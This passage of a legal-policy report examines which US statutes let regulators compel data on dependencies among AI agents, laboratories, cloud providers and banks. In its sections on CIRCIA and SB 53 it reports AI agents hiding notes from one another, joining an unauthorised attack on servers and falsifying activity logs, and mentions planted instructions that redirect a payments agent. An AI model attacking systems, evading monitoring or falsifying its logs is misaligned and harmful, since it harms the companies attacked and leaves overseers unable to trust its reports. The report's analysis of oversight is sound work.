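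The Act dates from 1962 and does not mention AI. Its list of covered services includes sorting cheques, calculating interest and "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Other provisions extend the Act to a wider range of activities that banking law permits, including processing financial data.

The payments agent almost certainly qualifies, because it does work that the bank's payments staff would otherwise do. A laboratory whose hosted model assesses loan applications or matches invoices for a bank would also find it hard to argue that it does not qualify, because it runs the model on computers it controls or rents, using the bank's data, and returns a result that the bank uses in its business.

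A laboratory could reply that it merely supplies a general tool, much as a software company supplies a spreadsheet. That argument is stronger when the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself, because the developer then performs no continuing service. It is weaker for a hosted model, since the laboratory does the computing each time the bank sends a request.

Regulators' treatment of cloud companies supports this reading. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon Web Services site in Virginia that April. A cloud company also sells a general service to customers in every industry, and may know less about how a bank uses it than an AI laboratory knows about the prompts its model processes.

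The laboratory in the example network sells to the software firm, not to the bank. The words "or otherwise" suggest that the Act does not require a direct contract, which helps the regulator. The regulator would still have to show that the laboratory was performing a service for the bank and not just providing an input to the software firm. It might avoid having to prove this by examining the software firm first and asking for its records on the laboratory.

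There appears to be no public record of a Bank Service Company Act examination of a specialist AI developer. One may still have taken place, because the agencies treat examination reports as confidential and normally share them only with the supplier and the banks it serves.

The Act sets no specific fine for a supplier that refuses to cooperate. The agencies can issue orders to carry out the Act, and they have strong powers over the bank, which may have to choose between keeping the supplier and satisfying its regulator. This pressure works well on a software firm that sells mainly to banks, but less well on an AI laboratory that earns most of its money elsewhere.

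The power also depends on who regulates the supplier's customer. The federal regulator of credit unions lost similar authority over suppliers at the end of 2001. The Bank Service Company Act does not cover services to an independent hedge fund, even if the fund's trading agents use the same model as a dozen banks.

### When Congress asks for the connections themselves

During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to see how the failure of one firm would affect others. Congress responded in three parts of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, where it called for information about links between firms.

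Section 165(d)(2) (12 U.S.C. 5365(d)(2)) covers credit exposure, which is how much one firm could lose if another failed to pay. The largest bank holding companies and other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises would each report their exposure to other significant firms and those firms' exposure to them. If Bank A had lent Bank B $5 billion, both would report the loan. A regulator could then compare the two reports and find discrepancies, which it could not do if only one bank reported.

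The statute covers exactly the right connections, but it has not produced a map of them because the Federal Reserve never issued a final rule requiring the planned reports. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC proposed quarterly reports in 2011, then left them out of the final rule that autumn. In 2018 Congress changed the wording from "shall" to "may", so the Federal Reserve can now choose whether to require them. The Federal Reserve collects some similar data through other forms, including reports on large banks' biggest counterparties.

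Congress had more success with swaps, which are contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or a currency. Dodd-Frank amended the Commodity Exchange Act to require that every swap be reported to a registered data repository (7 U.S.C. 2(a)(13)(G)). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission then wrote rules on which party reports, how quickly, and in what format (17 CFR part 45). A swap dealer generally has until the end of the next business day to report a swap.

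Each report identifies both parties, gives the transaction a unique code and records the terms. Regulators can therefore follow a single contract as it changes and add up one firm's contracts with all its counterparties. A similar record for interconnections between AI agents would identify both agents, the companies behind them and the transaction they agreed to.

Swaps are easier to report, however, because a swap has a legal definition and a clear moment when the parties agree to it. The two agents in link 5 might exchange 200 messages about a discount and agree on nothing. A law would have to specify whether each message, each negotiation or only the final deal must be reported. Even if two AI agents agreed a swap, the report would show the contract between their owners but not which models negotiated it.

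### From statute to daily data: the repo market

Dodd-Frank also created the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury Department, to collect and analyse data on financial stability. Under 12 U.S.C. 5344, the Office can require "periodic and other reports" from any financial company to assess whether the company, or a market or activity in which it takes part, threatens the financial stability of the United States. The Office must first coordinate with the company's regulators and use their data where possible. Under 12 U.S.C. 5343(f), it can issue a subpoena if its director finds in writing that it needs the data and has coordinated with those regulators. A court can enforce the subpoena.

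The Office has used its power to collect data on repurchase agreements, or repos, in which one firm sells securities to another and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. For example, a hedge fund might sell Treasury bonds worth $100 million for $98 million and buy them back the next day for slightly more than that. The fund is in effect taking a short-term loan with the bonds as collateral.

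The Office started with repos that go through a clearing house, a central company that stands between the two sides and already has records of both. It issued a rule for these in 2019. Data on repos agreed directly between two firms was harder to collect because no central company held it, and the Office took several more steps to get it.

| Step | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2010 | Congress authorised the Office to require reports from financial companies |
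| Pilots | 2015 and 2022 | Volunteer dealers supplied samples, which showed what firms could report |
| Proposed rule | January 2023 | The Office published its definitions, thresholds and data fields for comment |
| Final rule | May 2024 | The duty became binding on firms above the thresholds |
| First reports from dealers | December 2024 | Large securities dealers began daily reporting |
| Reports from other firms | 2025 | The rule extended the duty to other large participants |

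The rule in 12 CFR part 1610 generally applies to firms with at least $10 billion in relevant repo commitments on an average day. They report each transaction, including the parties, the interest rate and the securities that back the loan. The threshold limits the reporting burden to a small number of firms while still covering much of the market.

The first compulsory data on these direct repos came more than 14 years after the statute. Much of that delay reflects the Office's priorities, since the rule took about 16 months from proposal to final text. But the pilots were also useful, because a regulator cannot write good data fields for a market it has never observed. An agency that wanted data on AI agents would face the same problem, with less agreement about what counts as a transaction.

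It would also need identifiers for AI models and agents. The Office helped launch the Legal Entity Identifier, which the repo reports, DORA and the British register all use to match companies. No comparable code exists for models or agents across the financial system. A company code could show that two banks buy from the same laboratory, but not whether they use the same version of its model.

### Why the financial powers stop at the AI supplier

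The Office could probably use its existing authority to ask financial companies about AI. It could write a rule requiring large banks and hedge funds to report which models their trading agents use, on the grounds that many agents with the same flaw might all sell at once. The rule would create a standing duty like DORA's, and it could extend to hedge funds that the Bank Service Company Act does not cover. The Office would have to connect its questions to financial stability, so it would have a stronger case for asking about trading and payments than about software that drafts emails.

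But the Office could not normally send the same questions to the laboratory. The Act's definition of a financial company generally includes banks, insurers and companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities. Processing financial data can count as a financial activity, so an American software firm that sold payments agents only to banks might qualify. A laboratory with customers in every industry would fall far below 85%. The Office would have to learn about the laboratory from financial firms, which may not know which model their software suppliers use.

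The credit and swap provisions are limited in a different way, because they cover only money that one firm owes or could owe another. A bank can depend on a laboratory without either owing the other much. Suppose the bank pays the laboratory $200,000 a month for a model that handles $3 billion of payments a day. An outage would stop those payments, but a report of credit exposure might show only one unpaid monthly bill, or nothing if the bank paid in advance.

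## Other US powers: market studies, incident reports and state AI laws

Several US legal powers apply directly to AI companies, even those that do little work for banks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can question companies before anything goes wrong. The Commerce Department can too, if the technology has ties to a foreign adversary. Incident-reporting laws provide information mainly after a failure.

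| Power | Before a failure | Only after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| FTC special reports | Suppliers, customers and contracts of the companies questioned | Accounts of past failures, if the FTC asks |
| Commerce supply chain rules | Technology with ties to a foreign adversary | Nothing further unless Commerce asks |
| Federal cyber incident reports | Nothing | The systems affected and the weakness exploited |
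| California and New York AI laws | Safety policies and some summaries of risk | Short descriptions of the gravest incidents |

### How the FTC orders a special report

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) lets the Commission order companies to file "annual or special" reports about their business, including their "relation to other corporations, partnerships, and individuals". That wording almost exactly describes dependencies between companies. The FTC doesn't need to suspect a breach, because the section authorises studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, as the FTC explained when it began a study of chatbots in September 2025.

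The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* from that study shows the usual steps.

1. The commissioners pass a resolution that defines the subject.
2. The FTC serves an order on each company, with a list of questions and a deadline, in this case 45 days.
3. Within 14 days, the company tells FTC staff which questions it cannot fully answer and gives the names and addresses of whoever holds the missing information.
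4. The company files its answers, and an official swears to them.
5. The FTC may publish findings, but it combines or anonymises confidential commercial information.

The third step would be especially useful for mapping AI dependencies. A software firm that did not know where its model ran would have to name the company that knew, and the FTC could then send that company an order.

### Two studies of AI companies

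The FTC has used this power on AI companies at least twice since 2024.

| | AI partnerships | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | January 2024 | September 2025 |
| Recipients | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI |
| Subject | Deals between cloud providers and AI developers | Safety, especially for children, and how the companies make money |
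| Time to answer | 45 days | 45 days |
| Findings | Staff report in January 2025 | Apparently none published by early December 2026 |

The first study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC asked for the agreements behind each deal and the companies' strategic reasons for it, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). FTC technology staff noted that the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment and that all three cloud companies also developed their own models. The staff report described terms that committed developers to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud services. In the example network, this information would describe link 3, the laboratory's reliance on its cloud provider. A bank's DORA register might name both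 companies but would not show that they had a contract with each other.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who later became the FTC's chair, objected to the part of the report that speculated about future harm but thought the report's description of the layers of AI technology could be useful. A study of agents that kept to the facts might therefore win support from commissioners who disagree about regulation.

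The chatbot study required more detail about the products themselves. Each company had to report which model every chatbot used, on what dates, and any third party that had developed the model. Companies also had to identify third parties that helped generate or refine the chatbot's answers, and hand over the relevant agreements. The FTC has therefore already compelled AI companies to report the equivalent of link 2. But it did not ask about interconnections, because the order covered products that simulate human communication and defined a user as a human in the United States.

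Publication can take much longer than 45 days. The partnership study took about a year, and an earlier one on social media and video streaming ran from December 2020 to September 2024. FTC staff can use the answers in the meantime, but other regulators and the public may wait years for a report that leaves out the company names.

### Exempt companies and weak fines

Section 6(b) exempts banks, savings institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers such as telephone companies. The FTC can study insurance only if a congressional committee asks it to. Non-profits are also generally outside its authority, so it might be unable to compel reports from a non-profit foundation that runs a directory where AI agents find their tools.

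Despite the exemption for banks, the closing part of section 6 lets the FTC require reports from exempt companies where this is necessary to investigate an industry that is not engaged in banking. In a study of agent software, the FTC could argue that it needs an American bank to name the software firms that supply its agents. The bank could reply that those firms can provide that information. The FTC would have a better case for asking about failures that only the bank had seen.

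A company that ignores an order faces a penalty of about $700 a day, starting 30 days after the FTC sends a notice of default. That is roughly $256,000 a year, a negligible sum for a large AI developer. At the FTC's request, the Justice Department can also ask a court to order compliance, and filing a wilfully false report is a crime. As with section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the threat of court action gives companies a stronger reason to comply than the fine does.

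### A draft order on agent integrations

The FTC could adapt its chatbot order to study how companies connect AI agents to outside models, tools and other agents. It could easily tie this to its responsibilities for competition, since a software firm may be unable to leave its model supplier, and for consumer protection, since an agent may spend a customer's money on a stranger's instructions.

The FTC often limits these studies to nine companies, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House clearance for sending identical questions to ten or more. For this study, it might choose three laboratories, three firms that sell agents, two cloud marketplaces and a directory of tools. The main questions could be as follows.

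| Draft question | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| List your 100 largest business customers whose agents can make payments without human approval. | Link 1 |
| For each agent product, name every outside model used since 1 January 2026, with versions and dates. | Link 2 |
| Name the companies whose computers run each model. | Link 3 |
| For each month, list the 100 outside tools your agents called most often, who operates them, and whether you have a contract. | Link 4 |
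| For each month, list the 100 outside companies whose agents dealt most often with yours, and state how you identified them. | Link 5, as seen from one side |
| Describe every failure since 1 January 2026 that affected more than one customer, and how it spread. | Links that had already caused harm |

The chatbot order asked for the 100 most popular chatbot characters, which sets a precedent for asking only about the most used items. This limit reduces the reporting burden, but it can miss dangerous links that are rarely used. For example, a tool that agents call twice a month to approve large transfers would not make the list. The FTC could also ask about any tool or agent that can trigger a payment above a certain amount.

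The order would also need to request log data explicitly. The chatbot order instructed companies that provide communications or remote computing services not to hand over customer records it did not specifically request.

One set of answers would soon be out of date, but the FTC can require new ones every year because its authority covers "annual or special" reports. It did this in the 1970s, when it required several hundred large manufacturers to report on each line of their business, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. A one-off order cannot recover data that no longer exists, whereas an annual report on agents would give companies a reason to start keeping the necessary logs.

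No commissioner appears to have proposed such a study, although the FTC's chair co-leads the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Even a good order would probably miss link 6, because the nine recipients might not know which model the equipment supplier runs.

### Commerce's rules on foreign technology

The Commerce Department can review, restrict or ban technology transactions that involve companies owned, controlled or directed by a foreign adversary such as China or Russia. Its rules on information and communications technology and services (15 CFR part 791) expressly cover technology integral to AI. BIS, which also conducts the industrial surveys, runs the programme.

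BIS can require anyone involved in a covered transaction to provide complete information about it under oath, without waiting for a failure. The maximum civil penalty is more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are far heavier than those for refusing an FTC order.

The rules cover only connections to foreign adversaries because they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. In May 2019, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' technology in Executive Order 13873, and Commerce wrote the rules to carry out that order. If every bank in the country relied on one faulty American model, BIS could not use these rules to investigate.

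The rules are broad, however, for technology that does fall within them. A "transaction" includes acquiring, installing or using a product, so it need not involve a contract or payment. If the equipment supplier were American and ran a free model from a Chinese laboratory, BIS could ask it about link 6, which most other powers do not cover. BIS would first have to find the supplier, and the supplier might object that published model weights are "informational materials", which the emergency powers law largely protects from regulation.

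BIS has already used these rules to impose a standing duty on one industry. A January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars requires manufacturers and importers to certify that their products comply with a ban on certain Chinese and Russian technology. A similar rule for AI agents would make companies check which models and tools their products use. But a certificate that an agent uses no banned model does not show which model it uses, so BIS would still have to ask the company.

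### The federal cyber incident law is still waiting for its rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. They will also have to report ransom payments within 24 hours of making them.

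Those duties do not apply yet. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finalizing it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending on 10 November. A major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so even if the White House approves it this month, companies will not have to report before 2027. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

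The proposed rule would have covered an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Those sectors include finance and information technology, so the rule could reach large American banks, cloud providers and AI laboratories. Many public commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope. CISA held more meetings with companies in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) suggests that these meetings offer clues to the final text.

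### Would a failure that spreads between agents count?

CIRCIA covers only "substantial" incidents, and the law's basic definition of an incident requires harm to information or computer systems "without lawful authority", which usually means an attack or a break-in. The table shows how this definition applies to several events, assuming their effects are substantial and the final rule covers the companies involved.

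| Event | Probably reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants instructions in the equipment supplier's agent, which make the bank's agent send payments | Yes | The attacker has interfered with the bank's system without authority |
| An attack on the cloud provider stops the agents of 40 banks | Yes | The law expressly covers loss of service through a compromised cloud provider |
| The tool server returns a wrong exchange rate by mistake, and agents at 40 banks lose money | No | Nobody acted without lawful authority |
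| A routine model update makes agents approve false invoices | No, unless someone tampered with the update | The laboratory was entitled to update its model |
| A laboratory's agent breaks into another company's servers on its own initiative | Yes, by the company whose servers it entered | The access was unauthorised, even though no person ordered it |

Whether the law requires a report therefore depends on how a failure began, not how far it spread. A mistake could pass through a thousand AI agents and stop payments across the country without triggering a report, while a serious attack on one bank would trigger one. This rule is sensible for a cybersecurity agency, but it would leave out many of the failures that concern regulators of AI agents.

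When an attack spreads, CIRCIA could be a good way to find what connects its victims. Each report must describe the affected systems, their function, and the weakness the attacker exploited. If 40 banks described the same fault in the same payments agent, CISA could trace it to a common supplier. But the law does not require the supplier to list its other customers, so CISA would have to find other banks that used the agent but had not yet noticed a problem.

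CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports in November 2026. Mascellino reports that filers use it to state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. An agent that exceeds its instructions does not clearly fit any of these categories. CISA has not announced whether it will use the form under the final rule.

If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court. The law sets no fine for missing the 72-hour deadline. It limits regulators' use of a report to take action against the company that filed it, which should make companies more willing to report candidly.

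### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Unlike BIS's proposed rule, the Act makes clear that later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act covers four kinds of incident:

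- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack by a model that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

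Few failures in a network of payments agents would qualify. If a faulty model caused banks to lose $200 million but hurt nobody, the laboratory would probably have nothing to report, because the loss would be too small. The software firm and the bank would have no duty unless they had trained a large enough model themselves.

The OpenAI incident in the summer of 2026 shows how high the reporting threshold is. During an internal cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving secret notes for one another, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, according to Mission Local. Some agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

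That conclusion is open to question. The Act excludes deception in a test only if the test was designed to provoke it, and this one was designed to measure hacking skills. Falsified logs also look like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The state's better argument is that the behaviour did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Regulators could reasonably disagree, because hundreds of agents had cooperated in a real attack.

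Even a qualifying report might contain little about links, because the developer need not list the outside systems that the model reached. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and plainly, and state whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so the operator of a tool that the model reached could also describe the incident.

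The public does not yet know how many reports developers have filed. The California Legislature exempted the reports from public records law, though officials may pass them to other state agencies or the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with the Act, Mission Local reports.

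SB 53 also produces some information before a failure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety policies. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A summary might reveal that a developer lets its agents run with little supervision, but it would not have to mention customers' agents or the tools those agents call. Each violation of the Act carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

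### What California can demand after an incident

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has other ways to get information once something has gone wrong. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued the company.

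Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit alleges OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices amount to a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If the case proceeds, both sides can demand relevant documents from each other, and the state could seek logs of the systems that OpenAI's agents entered. The logs could show the agents' connections in more detail than an SB 53 report, but only for the incidents in dispute.

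In November, state officials also recommended expanded incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and outside testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations do not bind companies. New California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators agree to act sooner (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028.

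The most useful addition for mapping dependencies would be a modest California requirement that each incident report name the outside systems involved and the customers affected, if the developer knows them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), argues that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

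### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to report under it. An earlier version, which legislators passed in June 2025, defined an incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. It included a model acting without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That definition would have fitted the attack on Hugging Face better than SB 53's does.

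The final Act largely follows California's definitions after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated. But developers must report within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks and insurers. That could help the department identify dependencies. If a laboratory reported a dangerous fault in its model, the department could use its separate powers over banks to ask which of them used that model. It would have to ask because the laboratory's report does not have to name any banks.

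### Federal attempts to override state laws

Both state laws still stood in early December 2026, despite a year of federal efforts to override laws like them. An executive order alone cannot override state law, but Congress can do so by statute, and courts can strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main federal attempts.

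| Date | Federal action | Effect by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withholds some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones | Has not overridden any state law by itself |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation |
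| 1 July 2026 | The FTC seeks comments on a policy statement that federal rules can override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | A proposal, which privacy advocates say exceeds the FTC's authority |

The pressure may still have influenced the states. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May before any court had ruled. California and New York could face similar lawsuits.

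Congress could settle the matter, but the proposals have changed quickly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, and Democrats will control the House from January.

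The FRONTIER Act would preserve state rules for companies that deploy or use AI, so New York might still be able to make a business report which model its purchasing agent runs on, even if the state could no longer impose new incident-reporting duties on the laboratory that developed the model. A state could then get information about link 6 from the equipment supplier, although neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act currently provides for this.

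## Legal limits on compelled reporting

A company can challenge a demand for dependency data even if the statute looks broad. Some objections stop an agency from collecting the information, but most only require it to narrow its questions, complete a missing procedure or keep the answers confidential.

### The Fourth Amendment and agency demands

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Agencies that demand business records do not need the probable cause (good grounds to suspect a crime) that police generally need before they search. In *Okla. Press Pub. Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas from an official who enforced wage and hour law. The US Supreme Court required only that the law authorise the inquiry, that the agency describe the records clearly enough, and that the records be relevant.

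Four years later, in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this approach to the FTC's power to order special reports. The FTC had required salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order against them. Under the Court's three-part test, the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. A corporation also cannot refuse to answer on the ground that it would incriminate itself.

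This test gives a software firm little basis for refusing a request to name the models and tools its agents use. The firm would have a better case against a demand for "all records of agent activity", because one agent can produce millions of log entries and few may be relevant. But the Court expected companies to ask the agency for reasonable terms before they sued, which the salt producers had not done, so the software firm should first offer something smaller, such as one month of logs.

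The Court also remarked that the FTC could not use its reporting power to make carmakers file actual cars. By the same logic, the FTC could demand a description of an agent but would struggle to justify demanding a working copy as part of a "report".

Inspections are subject to a separate limit. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. The Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4 in June 2015 because hotels had no "opportunity for pre-compliance review", according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. A hotel must be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before the city can punish it for refusing.

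The Court allows looser rules for closely regulated industries, but has recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because they pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). The government could argue that the most advanced AI poses such a risk. But AI has no comparable history of close regulation, and Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* reads the hotel decision as restricting the exception.

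Companies can already object to BIS surveys and FTC orders, since they can contest a subpoena or court action before they have to comply. *Patel*, which requires that chance to object, would matter more if Congress let inspectors examine a company's live agent logs at any time and fine it immediately for refusing.

### Confidential answers and public statements

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply.

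| Test | Typical use | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The duty reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* (1980), or intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
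| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, so the choice of test often decides the case. The Supreme Court made the lightest test, *Zauderer*, harder to rely on in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it struck down a California law requiring notices at crisis pregnancy centres. It refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notices concerned the highly controversial subject of abortion. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that lower courts have since treated scientific disputes as controversial too, and have struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate.

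A requirement to report confidentially to an agency is easier to defend than a public one. The D.C. Circuit (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington, considered an investment manager's objection to giving the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) details that the manager wanted to keep secret. The court asked only whether the requirement was a rational way to achieve the law's aim, because the SEC was the manager's only audience. It also held that the requirement did not take the manager's property without compensation, since a trade secret keeps its value if the recipient must protect it. BIS and the FTC could cite this decision to support a confidential survey.

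The law is less settled in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court covering California, where several leading AI laboratories are based. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), drug makers challenged a requirement to report to Oregon on expensive drugs whose prices had risen by at least 10% in a year. The court saw "several compelling reasons" not to presume that strict scrutiny applies to reports to an agency. It classed the drug makers' reports as commercial speech and upheld the requirement.

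But the same court had applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). California had required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children, and the court objected that this made them give opinions. The wording of an AI survey therefore matters. A company can answer "Name every outside model your agents use" with facts about its product, but "Explain whether your agents could harm society" requires an opinion on a disputed subject, and a court might apply strict scrutiny to that question even if the answers were kept confidential.

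A survey that reveals political or religious associations may also violate the First Amendment, even if the agency keeps the answers confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) describes as less rigorous than strict scrutiny but still relatively stringent. An AI laboratory's customer list might include unions, churches and campaign groups. An agency studying payment systems could avoid the problem by excluding such customers from its survey.

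### A ruling on data about other companies

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about public climate disclosures that also raises difficulties for compelled reporting of dependency data. California requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report greenhouse gas emissions. The court held that the state could probably require them to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but probably not the emissions of other companies in their supply chains.

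The second duty failed because it concerned "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court therefore treated the reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that companies would have had to collect the data from suppliers or rely on estimates. The court did not think either method was accurate enough to justify the duty.

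A bank could object similarly to a duty to find out which cloud provider runs the model behind its payments agent. The government could answer that the bank's own payments depend on that provider, so the information bears more directly on the bank's business than a supplier's emissions do. It could add that a supervisor would want the data for its own use, not for publication to investors. *Sanchez* is also a preliminary ruling that a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still review.

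It would be safer for an agency to ask each company only about the links it takes part in. A bank, for example, would name its software firm, the software firm would name its AI laboratory, and the laboratory would name its cloud provider. The agency could then match the answers itself. It would have to question more companies, but it would get better data and have a stronger legal case.

Publication would weaken that case. California's AB 2013 makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, and xAI sued to block it. In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that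 the summaries are factual and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation that supports such laws, argues in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs to know more about how these systems are built. That is a good reason for some public disclosure, but a supervisor can look for shared dependencies without publishing every company's suppliers. Publication would also create administrative work. Manufacturers had reportedly made more than 10,500 trade secret claims under Oregon's drug price law by December 2023, for example.

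### Whether the statute covers the question

An agency must also show that Congress gave it the power it is using. A president cannot grant that power by executive order alone, because an order binds private companies only if it rests on the Constitution or a statute, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023) explains.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes broad readings of old statutes riskier. The Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide the meaning themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but the courts decide how far it extends. For section 705 of the Defense Production Act, judges would decide what counts as an industry study without deferring to BIS, though they could still give officials some latitude over which facts such a study needs.

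In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it could make the power industry shift generation away from coal. Under the major questions doctrine, the Court required clear authorisation from Congress because the claimed power had large economic and political consequences and the agency had found it in a little-used provision.

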